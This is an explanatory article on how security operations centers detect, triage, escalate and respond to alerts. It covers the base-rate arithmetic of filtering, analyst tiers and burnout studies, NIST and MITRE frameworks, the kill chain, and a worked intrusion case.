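# How security operations centers split defense into detection, triage and response

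## What does a security operations center do with an alert?

A security operations center (SOC) is the team, with its tools, that watches an organization's computers, networks and accounts for attacks and responds to any it finds. Novak, Hueca and colleagues (2025), in *The ontology for SOC creation assistance and replication*, say that a SOC needs at least two functions, network monitoring and incident response, and that no single blueprint suits organizations with different goals, budgets and threats. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center*, a guide from a US not-for-profit research company, lists arrangements ranging from a small business where someone handles security on top of other duties to a national center that serves a whole country. Some organizations buy the service from an outside company.

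Debar (2021), in *Security Operations & Incident Management Knowledge Area*, traces the field to a report James Anderson wrote at the start of the 1980s. Anderson argued that computer systems could not be fully protected, because doing so would cost too much and would require complete control over them, which would make them hard to use. Organizations therefore needed ways to detect the attacks that got through. The first commercial system for detecting intrusions from network traffic appeared in 1996. Such sensors soon produced more alerts than operators could manage one at a time, and the central platforms of today's SOCs were developed in response.

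### One alert, from the attachment to the incident lead

In an invented but ordinary case, a finance employee opens an e-mail attachment that looks like an invoice. A small program in the document makes the word processor start a command shell, which contacts a server that no machine in the company has contacted before. The laptop records all of this. Records that computers, networks and accounts produce about their own activity are called telemetry. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets. Both a routine login and the start of the strange shell are events.

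Endpoint detection and response software (EDR) runs on the laptop and reads its telemetry. One of its rules flags word processors that start command shells, which documents seldom need. The rule matches, so the EDR raises an alert, a notice that activity matched a detection rule or model. The alert lists the laptop, the user, the two processes and the time. EDR can cut a machine off the network by itself, but this company has set it to report only, so nothing on the laptop changes yet. MITRE considers data from endpoints such as laptops and servers generally more informative than network traffic for detecting and confirming intrusions. In this case, a network sensor would have recorded a connection to an unfamiliar address but not the document that caused it.

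The alert then goes to the SIEM (security information and event management) system, the central store where analysts search telemetry and alerts from the whole organization. The SIEM first has to convert the alert to its own format. Debar compared six common alert formats, which have between 48 and 166 fields, and found no consensus among vendors on what an alert should contain. SIEM makers write the converters themselves and may lose or misread some of the information.

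The next step is enrichment, which adds context to the alert. Software looks up the laptop in the company's inventory and finds that its owner can approve payments. It compares the unfamiliar address with lists of servers that attackers have used, then searches the mail logs and finds that four colleagues received the same attachment. The SIEM can also group alerts that concern one threat, attach a new alert to an open incident, or discard alerts that match a known pattern of false alarms. These steps change only the record, not the laptop, and they depend on work that other people did earlier. If the inventory still lists the laptop's previous owner, an engineer who runs command shells all day, the added context will mislead whoever reads it.

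An analyst now opens the enriched alert and triages it, deciding whether to close it or pass it on for investigation. According to Debar, the analyst can ignore the alert, follow an established procedure, or escalate it to more skilled colleagues, whom many centers arrange in tiers. In the laptop case, the analyst has to rule out a benign trigger, an alert whose rule matched correctly although the activity was legitimate. This is possible because some accounting add-ins start a shell. The unfamiliar server and the four other copies of the attachment make that explanation less likely, so the analyst writes a short verdict, marks the ticket as an incident and starts a playbook.

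The NIST guidance uses the definition of "incident" in United States law. An incident is any event that, without legal permission, puts data or computer systems in present or imminent danger of exposure, tampering or loss of service. An event that violates the law or security policy, or imminently threatens to, is also an incident. When an organization declares an incident, it starts its response plan, which includes duties to coordinate and to notify.

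A playbook is a procedure for handling one kind of alert or incident. Nelson and colleagues mean steps that people perform, but security agencies also use the word for procedures that software executes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) describes platforms for security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) that apply predefined playbooks when specific events occur, for instance by isolating the source of the event in the network. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025) distinguishes these from SIEM platforms, which collect, centralize and analyze logs but do not respond automatically.

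In the laptop case, the playbook makes the EDR block all of the machine's network connections except the EDR's own, checks that the block took effect, and records the result in the ticket. This is containment, which means stopping an attack from spreading. It is the first step that changes more than records, because the employee can no longer pay suppliers that afternoon. Debar points out that cutting a machine off also makes it harder to patch or back up, and that blocking accounts and services can temporarily hurt an organization more than the attack would. He reports that system and network operators are clearly reluctant to automate this part of the work because they fear losing control over complex environments. NIST's guidance is more favorable to automatic containment, but it recommends that incident handlers remain able to choose and perform containment actions by hand.

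Isolating one laptop does not establish what happened, so an incident lead takes over the ticket and decides what else to check. NIST suggests that organizations consider naming a lead for each incident. The lead may check whether any of the four colleagues opened the attachment, whether the shell copied the employee's password and anyone has used it since, and whether somebody has changed a supplier's bank details. Nelson and colleagues write that estimating the magnitude of an incident is often one of the most challenging aspects of response. They warn that a superficial search can let the incident continue indefinitely on other targets without the organization's knowledge.

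The lead also chooses a strategy. Rebuilding the laptop at once returns the employee to work. Watching the attacker may reveal what he is after, but it also gives him time to reach other systems, so the NIST guidance calls intentional delay potentially dangerous and says the legal department should discuss it first. The lead can redirect people and order further isolation but may well lack the authority to shut down the payment system. NIST expects an organization's policy to state which roles may disconnect or shut down technology, and leadership may reserve decisions about critical services for itself. Passing the case upward is also escalation, which in common SOC usage means handing an alert or incident to someone with more skill, context or authority. NIST generally uses "escalation" to mean more resources or time, and "elevation" to mean a higher level of management.

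### The same work in the NIST guidance and MITRE's list

The NIST guidance, Special Publication 800-61 revision 3, came out in April 2025 and replaced the 2012 edition. The old edition described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues say they revised it because incidents have changed. In 2012, incidents were relatively rare and narrow, and a separate team could usually finish with one in a day or two. Now they are frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months.

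Revision 3 therefore divides incident response among the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing cyber risk. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself. In the laptop case, Detect runs from the EDR's rule to the declaration of an incident, Respond covers the isolation and the lead's investigation, and Recover begins when a technician rebuilds the machine. Govern, Identify and Protect are broader activities that continue whether or not anyone is attacking. For the laptop, Govern provides the policy that allows an analyst to disconnect a colleague's computer, Identify provides the inventory used for enrichment, and Protect provides the logs and backups.

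The NIST guidance lists outcomes, such as the containment of incidents, rather than a fixed sequence of steps. NIST considers detailed procedures too variable and too short-lived for a single static publication. The order of steps is therefore looser than the laptop case suggests. SOC analysts use "triage" for sorting alerts before anyone has declared an incident. NIST places that sorting under Detect and uses "triage" for the first review of incident reports, which may also come from outside the organization, for example from a stranger who complains that one of its machines is attacking his.

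MITRE divides the SOC by function, with no order in time. Its seven categories are:

- handling incidents, from the first sorting to the response
- studying attackers and searching for intrusions that no alert has reported
- operations beyond the core service
- managing weaknesses in the organization's systems
- designing and maintaining the center's own tools
- keeping staff and the wider organization informed and trained
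- running the center itself

The laptop alert is handled almost entirely within the first category. The analyst also relied on work in other categories, where engineers keep the EDR and the SIEM running and threat intelligence staff maintain the lists of hostile servers. Frameworks differ in how they divide this work. In *SOC Service Areas*, Rodman, Kraus and Novak (2024) compared three other frameworks and found gaps between them. The areas with a counterpart in all three were incident management, vulnerability management and log management.

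### How an incident changes the next alert

Suppose the incident lead finds that one of the four colleagues did open the attachment. That laptop raised no alert because the document started a scripting tool that the EDR's rule did not cover. A detection engineer widens the rule, tests it on past telemetry and deploys it. Over the following weeks, some of the wider rule's alerts turn out to be benign triggers, and the engineer uses the analysts' verdicts on them to write an exception for the accounting add-in.

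NIST's model puts this feedback in a category called Improvement, which collects lessons from all six functions and returns them to all six. One of its examples is discovering attacker behavior that detection technologies do not currently flag. Nelson and colleagues say teams should often share lessons as soon as they identify them, without waiting for recovery to end. Debar goes further and treats the entire field as a control loop like those engineers use for self-adjusting computer systems, with four steps (monitor, analyze, plan and execute) that rely on a shared base of knowledge. He distinguishes events, which the system produces and consumes, from knowledge, which is more stable. The widened rule is an example of knowledge, which the lead's team obtained from the events of one afternoon.

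Containment and analysis form a shorter loop within the response. Containment often reveals more about the attacker's methods and targets, and investigators analyze this information to decide what else to contain. If the isolated laptop keeps trying to reach a second unfamiliar server, the lead can search everyone else's logs for that server's address.

Organizations do not always complete the longer loop. Debar observes that major incidents generally lead to a review and policy changes, but that organizations may leave low-impact incidents out of the follow-up, even though these often consume a major part of incident management resources. If the analyst in the laptop case had wiped the machine and closed the ticket, the gap in the rule would have remained.

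### Bounded components and integrated judgment

Most of the steps in the laptop case have narrow limits, whether a person or a program carries them out. A bounded component is a person, a program or an AI agent (a language model that chooses and calls tools over several steps to finish a task) that meets four conditions. Its task is fixed before the case arises, its inputs come from a limited set of sources, it may make only a limited set of changes, and it stops once it reaches a defined result. Integrated judgment combines evidence from many components to decide what the attacker is doing and wants.

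| Component in the laptop case | Task | Inputs | Authority | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDR rule | Match one pattern of activity | Telemetry from one laptop | Raise an alert | Alert sent |
| Enrichment software | Add context | The alert, the inventory, address lists, mail logs | Edit the alert's record | All lookups done |
| Analyst at triage | Close the alert or pass it on | The enriched alert and whatever the analyst searches for in the SIEM | Change the ticket, start a playbook | Verdict written |
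| Isolation playbook | Cut off one machine | The laptop's identifier, the analyst's verdict | Block the laptop's connections | Block confirmed |
| Incident lead | Find out what happened and decide what to do | Anything that may bear on the case | Direct staff, order isolation; not shut down payments | None fixed in advance |

The EDR rule, the enrichment software and the playbook pass all four tests. The analyst is a borderline case, depending on how the center defines the job. An analyst who follows a checklist on a single screen has limited inputs, but the inputs are barely limited if the analyst may search the whole SIEM on a hunch. MITRE wants analysts to have enough structure for consistent and timely work, and the freedom to act on intuition and experience.

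The incident lead has limited authority and fails the other three tests. Each finding changes the task. Evidence may come from the mail logs, the bank or a conversation with the employee. The investigation ends when the lead believes the attacker has no access left, though the attacker has reason to hide. A change to a supplier's bank details might be the purpose of the attack or a clerk's routine update, and the EDR alert alone isn't enough to tell which.

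A component can pass all four tests and still be highly skilled or capable of harm. A malware specialist who receives one file and returns one report on what it does is a bounded component, despite having years of training. The isolation playbook passes every test, but it could halt the finance department's work if the verdict it acts on is wrong. Setting the limits also takes judgment, because the engineer who wrote the EDR rule had to form an opinion about how attackers behave.

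An attacker can ignore these limits and spread an intrusion over several machines, accounts and weeks, so that each component receives a small piece that looks harmless. Is the division of labor in a SOC already a case of defense by bounded components, and where does someone still have to judge what the attacker wants?

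## Why do alerts pass through several filters and tiers of analysts?

The rule that flagged the finance employee's laptop also flags accounting add-ins, which are far more common than attackers. Attacks make up a tiny share of what a network records, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts. The base rate is how often the thing a test looks for occurs, and ignoring it when judging a test is the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates the fallacy with a medical test that is 99% accurate and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber the sick.

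### What a second filter gains and loses

Suppose a company records 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector flags 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day this produces about 10 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so about 1% of the alerts are real. Bayes' theorem gives the general rule:

P(attack | alert) = P(alert | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alert | attack) × P(attack) + P(alert | no attack) × P(no attack)]

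Catching more malicious events would barely increase the share of alerts that are real, because a detector that caught all 10 would still produce about 1,000 false alerts. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would raise that share to about 9%.

The company therefore adds a context check, which uses enrichment results to discard alerts that look harmless. Suppose the check keeps 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones, and an analyst then reads the remaining alerts and keeps the same percentages of each.

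| After this stage | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real | Malicious events still in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% | 99% |
| Context check | 8.9 | 50 | 15% | 89% |
| Analyst | 8.0 | 2.5 | 76% | 80% |

Each stage multiplies the odds that an alert is real by the share of true cases it keeps divided by the share of false ones it keeps. The detector multiplies the odds by 990 (99% divided by 0.1%) and the context check by 18 (90% divided by 5%). Together, they turn starting odds of about 1 to 100,000 into roughly 1 to 6. The last column shows the drawback. A later stage cannot recover a true alert that an earlier one dropped, and it may discard others, so misses accumulate along the chain.

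The multiplication assumes that the stages make their errors independently. A harmless event that the detector wrongly flags must be no more likely than any other harmless event to be wrongly flagged by the context check. This assumption is most accurate when the two stages use different evidence. In the laptop case, the detector matched a pattern of processes, while the mail logs showed who else had received the attachment. If both stages relied on the processes, both would flag an odd but legitimate script. If the context check kept half of the false alerts instead of 5%, fewer than 2% of the remaining alerts would be real.

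Attackers can deliberately cause every stage to make the same mistake. An intruder who uses a stolen password and the company's own administration tools looks ordinary at each one. A less careful intruder may trigger several alerts, which give defenders several chances to notice the intrusion. If three alerts were independent and each had an 89% chance of getting through the detector and the context check, all three would be lost in only about one in 770 intrusions. But alerts on activity under the same stolen password are not independent, because an analyst who believes the employee is at the keyboard may close all three.

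Axelsson's example was a small installation with a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who also had other duties. It produced 1,000,000 audit records and had two intrusions a day, and he estimated that an average intrusion would affect ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off.

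Axelsson's calculation depends on how many false alarms a person will tolerate. He assumed a limit of 50% of all alarms and thought even that was too generous. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would have lost all trust in the device by that point, but nobody had yet run such experiments on intrusion detection. If he was right, the analyst's 90% in the table depends on how many false alerts the earlier stages pass on, and it will be lower for someone who reads 1,000 of them than for someone who reads 50.

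Axelsson also compared his requirement with published tests, in which several detectors raised false alarms ten to a thousand times too often. Those tests date from the 1990s and are weak evidence about current products. The arithmetic still applies, but a false-alarm rate means little unless an organization defines what counts as one event. Axelsson grouped ten audit records into each event. If he had counted each record as an event, the same rate would have produced ten times as many false alarms a day.

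### How many alerts a team can read

In the SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), Mathias Fuchs calculates that a mid-sized organization with 4,500 alerts a day would need 750 hours of work to give each alert ten minutes, or nearly 94 analysts working eight-hour shifts without breaks. TandemTrace sponsored the paper, which uses the company's platform to argue for pairing analysts with AI. The calculation is correct but assumes that a person reads every alert separately. If 200 alerts concern one misconfigured printer, an analyst can review them together instead of spending 33 hours on them one by one.

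Real teams are much smaller. Crowley (2025), in *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, which the software company Elastic sponsored, describes a typical SOC as having ten full-time staff. Most of his respondents were in the United States, and 79% of the SOCs ran around the clock. Ten people working forty hours each provide 400 hours a week, enough to fill two seats day and night. If they did nothing except triage, they could spend ten minutes on each of about 340 alerts a day, less than 8% of Fuchs's 4,500. In practice, some of the ten maintain tools, investigate incidents or manage the others.

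Fuchs adds that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace with alerts and that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. He credits both figures to the 2025 survey, but Crowley's report on that survey contains neither.

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) was independent of vendors but surveyed only 20 practitioners. Of these, 45% said they received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day. Those who received more than 100,000 worked for large enterprises whose SOCs had fewer than 20 analysts. Even 20 analysts splitting 100,000 alerts over one eight-hour shift would have under six seconds for each, so software has to discard or merge nearly all of them. One respondent found one actual threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 legitimate alerts in every 200. The worked example's rates of 1% and 15% are within this range of 1% to 25%.

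More hiring would help, but executives and practitioners disagree about how seriously their organizations take it. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), which also had sponsors, draws on responses from 444 practitioners and a separate group of 69 senior executives. It found that 59% of the executives thought management paid close attention to hiring and keeping SOC staff, compared with 32% of the practitioners. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*, practitioners most often named a lack of skilled staff as their main challenge, although only 14% chose it. Large companies can have understaffed SOCs too, as the British outsourcing company Capita did.

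### What each tier decides and passes on

The base-rate argument justifies several filters that use different evidence, but not several ranks of analyst. Centers use ranks mainly to save the time of people who can investigate difficult cases. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual arrangement, but notes that not every center has it.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 and above |
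|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Sorts alerts as they arrive and investigates them briefly | Finds out which systems an attack has reached | Specialist work such as threat hunting and penetration testing |
| May decide | Whether to close an alert or escalate it | Whether to block an activity, disable an account, keep watching or escalate | Depends on the specialty |
| Starts from | The alert and any context attached to it | Tier 1's report and further evidence | A hard case or a question of its own |

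Managers expect lower tiers to finish faster because the cases that move up are more complex. Tier 1 has the most bounded task, with a fixed question and two usual answers. Tier 2 has a broader task and may interrupt someone's work by disabling an account. In the laptop case, a tier 1 analyst could have recognized the strange shell as suspicious but left tier 2 to isolate the laptop, depending on company policy.

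Centers may restrict what lower tiers can see as well as what they can do. One analyst told Kokulu and colleagues that tiered SOCs limit visibility by tier because an analyst can make a mistake during escalation. Secrecy can also limit what analysts see. An engineer at a SOC with government customers told Alahmadi and colleagues that analysts may never see classified diagrams of a customer's network, even though they need to understand the network to judge its alerts.

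An escalation includes only what was recorded. For the laptop, that would be the original alert, the lookup results, the analyst's verdict and perhaps the searches behind it. It leaves out anything the analyst noticed but didn't record, such as a similar shell on a colleague's machine last week that he took for an add-in. It also leaves out the explanations he considered and rejected, so a tier 2 analyst may check them again or assume he checked one he never thought of.

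Some of this loss comes from analysts' difficulty explaining their decisions rather than from haste. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) studied triage in a working SOC and found that analysts often identified true threats correctly but struggled to justify their decisions accurately from the evidence. A correct verdict with a poor explanation is enough to move a case to tier 2, but it is much less useful to the person who has to work out what the attacker did next.

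Escalation also corrects only one kind of error. Tier 2 will probably recognize a false alert that tier 1 forwards, but nobody else may ever read a true alert that tier 1 closes. A supervisor could sample closed alerts, but true ones are so rare that this would uncover mistakes slowly. In the worked example, the context check discards about one true alert a day along with 950 false ones. A reviewer who examined 50 of the discarded alerts every day would come across a true one about once in 19 days.

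### What analysts and managers report

Kokulu and colleagues invited 57 SOC employees at 46 companies and interviewed the 18 who agreed. Eight were analysts and ten were managers, and they came from six industries. The interviews lasted about 45 minutes. Two researchers coded the transcripts and compared how often analysts and managers raised each problem.

| Problem | Analysts | Managers |
|---|---|---|
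| Poor view of devices and the network | 71% | 60% |
| Ineffective performance metrics | 50% | 10% |
| Malfunctioning tools | 38% | 67% |
| Too little automation | 33% | 78% |
| Slow response | 20% | 50% |
| Too many false positives | 13% | 20% |

At most eight analysts and ten managers answered, so one person can change a percentage by ten points or more. The interviews are better evidence of why the groups disagree than of how many people hold each view. Managers wanted automation because they wanted speed. One manager's center had deadlines ranging from 30 minutes for the most urgent attacks to 48 hours for the least urgent, and it met them 87% of the time. He was not satisfied, and when the interviewer asked what would help, he answered "Automation." An analyst objected that managers cared more about automation than about the work itself, and that its quality suffered.

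The dispute over metrics bears on the filters. Managers mostly relied on counts, such as incidents, tickets per analyst and minutes to close a case. The same analyst complained that counts of events include false positives and can make a center seem to improve. Alahmadi and colleagues note that some SOCs judge analysts by how many tickets they close. An analyst who wrongly closes a true alert in two minutes improves that number, at least until someone discovers the attack. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the number of incidents handled has been the most common metric in the SANS surveys for ten years in a row.

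Kokulu's most surprising result was that 15 of the 18 participants did not consider false positives a major problem. Alahmadi and colleagues set out partly to explain this. In their survey, 14 of 20 respondents agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed. They then interviewed 21 practitioners in seven SOCs. Most of the SOCs were in Britain and in the security industry, and five belonged to managed providers, which are outside companies that monitor their customers' systems. The 99% in the study's title is one lead analyst's estimate, not a measured rate, and the analyst added that "we still have to look at them".

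Analysts in the interviews distinguished false alarms, in which nothing relevant to security had happened, from benign triggers, like the accounting add-ins in the laptop case, but people seemed to be using one term for both. One customer sold drop-leaf tables, and each sale set off a rule that looked for the database command "drop table", which attackers use to destroy data. The provider couldn't switch the rule off because it might also catch a real attack. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the 99% were benign triggers. This may partly explain Kokulu's result, because an analyst who thinks of such alerts as noise could truthfully call false positives a minor problem. The two studies also covered different kinds of center, and Kokulu's participants said they corrected false positives one by one as they came up.

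For the arithmetic the distinction is irrelevant, because a benign trigger takes up an analyst's time like any other false alert. It does matter for the remedy. An engineer can reduce false alarms by writing a better rule, but only someone who knows the business can dismiss a benign trigger. Alahmadi's participants gave several examples:

- A customer's traffic stopped on a Friday, which analysts found alarming until they learned that its staff did not work on Fridays.
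- Large transfers to another company looked like theft, but the customer had just bought that company.
- A burst of unfamiliar network messages cost one team considerable effort. The network staff at the next desks had installed a new tool and told nobody.

Tier 1 analysts therefore read more benign triggers than any other tier, and often have the least knowledge to help dismiss them. Fear of blame may also discourage analysts from closing alerts. An engineer at one managed provider said most of its analysts were afraid not to report an alert, so they reported many to be safe. In the table's terms, such an analyst keeps nearly all the true alerts but also most of the false ones, and someone at the customer's organization has to sort them again.

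Much of the missing knowledge is never written in a manual. In Alahmadi's survey, 55% of practitioners said they relied on experience and tacit knowledge, which people can use but not fully put into words, for more than half of their work. Interviews are a poor way to study such knowledge, so one group of researchers took jobs in SOCs. *A Tale of Three Security Operation Centers* (2014) describes the start of the project, when one student worked as an analyst in each of three centers, two corporate and one at a public university. According to the project's poster, *Bringing Anthropology into Cybersecurity*, the fieldwork eventually covered four years and five centers, and the students' roles included level 1 and level 2 analyst.

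The best-known result concerns burnout, which leads analysts to misjudge events and to quit. For *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout* (2015), Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues spent six months in a corporate SOC, then checked their explanation against field notes from a university SOC. They traced burnout to vicious cycles among human, technical and managerial factors, and argued that common remedies such as career progression treat only the symptoms. Their model centers on analysts' skills, empowerment, creativity and growth. Microsoft explains that autonomy raises morale, unvaried tasks reduce creativity, and people grow by working creatively.

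Tier 1 can easily start such a cycle. A manager has good reason to limit a new analyst's authority, so he assigns checklists. The analyst then sees few unfamiliar problems, learns little from the familiar ones and gives the manager no reason to trust him with more. Evidence from two centers cannot show how common this pattern is. If it is common, it harms security as well as morale, because tired or resigned analysts will miss more of the true alerts in the queue.

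Sundaramurthy and colleagues later described a SOC as a system of contradictions. Their poster lists the conflict between specialization and expertise across fields, and procedures that both guide and restrict analysts. A center cannot remove either conflict just by writing more procedures. In *Turning Contradictions into Innovations*, Sundaramurthy, McHugh and colleagues (2016) concluded that new tools will probably gain acceptance only if they meet both the spoken and unspoken needs of analysts and managers.

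### Could a center do without tiers?

One analyst in Kokulu's study wanted SOCs to phase out tiers, and another already worked in a center without them. In such a center, everyone needs similar skills and can handle an incident alone. The second analyst said that when a tool failed, his group did the work by hand and trained anyone who couldn't.

Most of the case for having one analyst follow an alert from beginning to end comes from studies of tiered work. With no handoff, no information gets lost between analysts. In a tiered SOC, the least experienced analysts decide which alerts to close, and nobody reviews those decisions. A varied job also gives analysts a chance to learn. In a small in-house SOC, colleagues can share context without formal escalation. The security chief at one of the centers Alahmadi studied described an analyst who turned around and asked the manager sitting three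 feet away.

The main objection is that skilled people are scarce, and tiers save many of their hours. In the worked example, suppose tier 1 does the context check by hand, spending ten minutes on each of the detector's 1,010 daily alerts, and tier 2 spends an hour on each of the 59 that remain. The center then needs about 168 hours of triage and 59 hours of investigation a day. Without tiers, it needs roughly the same 227 hours, perhaps slightly fewer because nobody has to read a colleague's notes, but all of those hours must come from people able to complete an investigation.

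A separate tier 1 would save little if software did the context check with the same accuracy. Only 59 alerts a day would then reach a person, and at ten minutes each they would take less than ten hours. Two or three experienced analysts could triage them alongside their other work. AI triage tools could have the same effect, provided they do not discard more true alerts than the people they replace. The argument over tiers is therefore largely about how many alerts a center can safely remove before anyone reads them.

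Limits on authority are harder to give up, because a center may want a more experienced person to approve any order that could stop a colleague's work. It could keep that approval and still let any analyst investigate freely. Thimmaraju (2026), in *Before the Vicious Cycle Starts*, seeks to remedy burnout by designing each SOC role to allow "flow", the absorption people feel when a task matches their skill. Roles can be redesigned this way with or without tiers. Neither Kokulu's group nor Alahmadi's compared how many attacks tiered and untiered centers miss, so the choice between them still depends on argument and local experience.

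Even without tiers, analysts could still miss connections between alerts. If the finance laptop raises an alert on Monday and a file server raises another on Thursday, two equally senior analysts on different shifts may each find an innocent explanation and close their alert.

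## How do defenders break an attack into parts?

The analysts who closed Monday's laptop alert and Thursday's file-server alert might have connected the two alerts if each had noted which part of an attack theirs could represent. A strange shell on a laptop is a typical first step, and odd activity on a file server is a typical later one. Defenders mostly use two schemes to name these parts. Lockheed Martin's kill chain divides an intrusion into seven sequential stages, while MITRE's ATT&CK catalogs several hundred attacker actions without prescribing a sequence.

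### The seven stages of the kill chain

"Kill chain" is a military term for the steps from finding a target to assessing the damage after a strike. Planners call it a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, applied the idea to computer intrusions. They worked for Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer, and wrote about well-funded groups that spend years trying to steal secrets from the same organizations. They matched each stage to defensive measures:

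| Stage | What the attacker does | How defenders might notice | How they might block or hinder it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets | Web traffic statistics | Firewall rules |
| Weaponization | Packs an exploit and a remote-access program into a file, such as a PDF | Network intrusion detection | Network intrusion prevention |
| Delivery | Sends the file, for example by e-mail | A vigilant user | Web filters, antivirus scans in transit, delaying the file |
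| Exploitation | Gets the code to run, usually through a software flaw | Intrusion detection on the machine | Patches, memory protection |
| Installation | Installs a backdoor | Intrusion detection on the machine | Confining programs to part of the disk, antivirus |
| Command and control | Gives the machine orders from an outside server | Network intrusion detection | Firewall rules, slowing or redirecting the connection |
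| Actions on objectives | Steals or damages data, or moves to other machines | Audit logs | Limiting bandwidth, decoy systems |

In the laptop case, the EDR's alert belongs to the exploitation stage. An analyst can infer that delivery succeeded and search for the e-mail, then check whether the attacker went on to install a backdoor. Hutchins and colleagues recommend the same exercise for failed attacks. A blocked attachment may contain a new exploit, which could arrive by another route next time.

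Hutchins and colleagues' central claim is that "just one mitigation breaks the chain", because the attacker needs every stage to succeed. More stages therefore favor the defender, unlike in alert filtering, where a true alert has to survive every stage to reach an investigator. If defenders had an independent 50% chance of blocking each of five stages, only about 3% of attempts would get through. Persistent groups will try again, but Hutchins and colleagues think this helps defenders, because attackers reuse tools and servers to save money.

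One example is a series of three malicious e-mails that Lockheed Martin received in March 2009. The first went to five employees and carried a PDF that exploited a flaw Adobe had not yet patched. The second came from the same sender a day later. The third, with the subject "Celebrities Without Makeup", came almost three weeks later from a new sender and contained a PowerPoint exploit that neither Microsoft nor the defenders had known about. The defenders stopped it because the attacker had reused the internet address from the second attempt and the same backdoor. This is one company's account of an attacker who repeated himself, and it includes no successful attempts. If he had changed everything between attempts, the defenders would have had nothing to match, although the changes would have taken him more effort.

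### Tactics, techniques and procedures

MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as a knowledge base grounded in real-world observations. A tactic is an attacker's immediate aim, such as keeping access to a machine. A technique is a way of achieving it, such as scheduling a task that restarts the attacker's program. A procedure is how a particular attacker did it, down to the commands they used. Many techniques have sub-techniques. For example, scheduled tasks in general are T1053, and cron, the usual scheduler on Linux, is T1053.003.

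MITRE catalogs the procedures that hundreds of threat groups have been observed using and assigns each one to one or more techniques, which belong to one or more tactics (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024, *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*). The catalog therefore has no entry for a method that nobody has caught and reported.

Engineers link a detection rule to a technique by writing the technique's number in the rule's description, usually based on their own judgment. For example, a rule from the EDR product Carbon Black looks for a Windows utility running with the command that clears event logs, ignores two known legitimate uses, and is labeled T1070, Indicator Removal. When the rule matches, the analyst sees what happened and where it might fit in an attack. Some software also uses these labels to score how far an attack has advanced. Most of the rules that Virkud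 and colleagues examined were labeled with one technique, but a broad rule from Splunk, a SIEM maker, was labeled with six.

The current version is 20, which MITRE released in October 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) gives 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for Enterprise, the part of ATT&CK that covers ordinary company systems. New material includes attacks on American water utilities and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The two previous major versions changed more of the structure:

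- In version 18, as MITRE's *Updates* (2025) explains, "detection strategies" and "analytics" replaced the detection notes under each technique. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) describes strategies as high-level approaches and analytics as guidance for particular platforms. Version 20 has 703 strategies and 1,770 analytics for Enterprise.
- In version 19, MITRE's *Updates* for April 2026 split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Kegley (2026), in *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Unpacked*, a page from the security-testing company Cymulate, distinguishes attackers who blend in with legitimate activity from those who break or disable defenses.

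The split is useful in a SOC because an attacker who switches off the EDR leaves a gap in the telemetry, while one who uses an administrator's tools leaves records that look normal. It also means that some custom detection rules have to be relabeled. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* shows customers how to find and relabel theirs. Until they do, their coverage charts will be wrong, even though the rules still match the same events.

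### From a guessed password to a cryptocurrency miner

In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked ten of their own machines to create test cases for AI investigators. One was a Linux server with a weak password for root, the account that controls the whole machine. The attacker ran a program that guessed passwords over SSH, a protocol for remote login, until one worked. The attacker then installed a cryptocurrency miner, which uses the server's processor to earn money, set up three ways of surviving a restart or cleanup, and cleared the login log.

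| Part of the attack | Technique and tactic | What could see it | Alert in the test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the password | Brute Force (T1110), Credential Access | The server's login log; a network sensor would see repeated connections but not the passwords | Successful guess |
| Running shell commands | Unix Shell (T1059.004), Execution | EDR and the shell's history file; a network sensor would see only encrypted traffic | None for the commands themselves |
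| Scheduling a task | Cron (T1053.003), Persistence among others | EDR that watches scheduling files, or a careful search of the disk | Suspicious cron entry |
| Mining | Resource Hijacking (T1496), Impact | EDR; a network sensor would see the connection to the mining service | Miner started; outbound connection |

A fifth alert reported a change to the programs that start automatically. It probably concerned the attacker's system service, because Wang and colleagues list his change to root's shell start-up file among the traces that raised no alert. They designed each case so that only 30–40% of the attacker's actions could trigger alerts, and the missing alert is therefore weak evidence of how often real products miss such changes.

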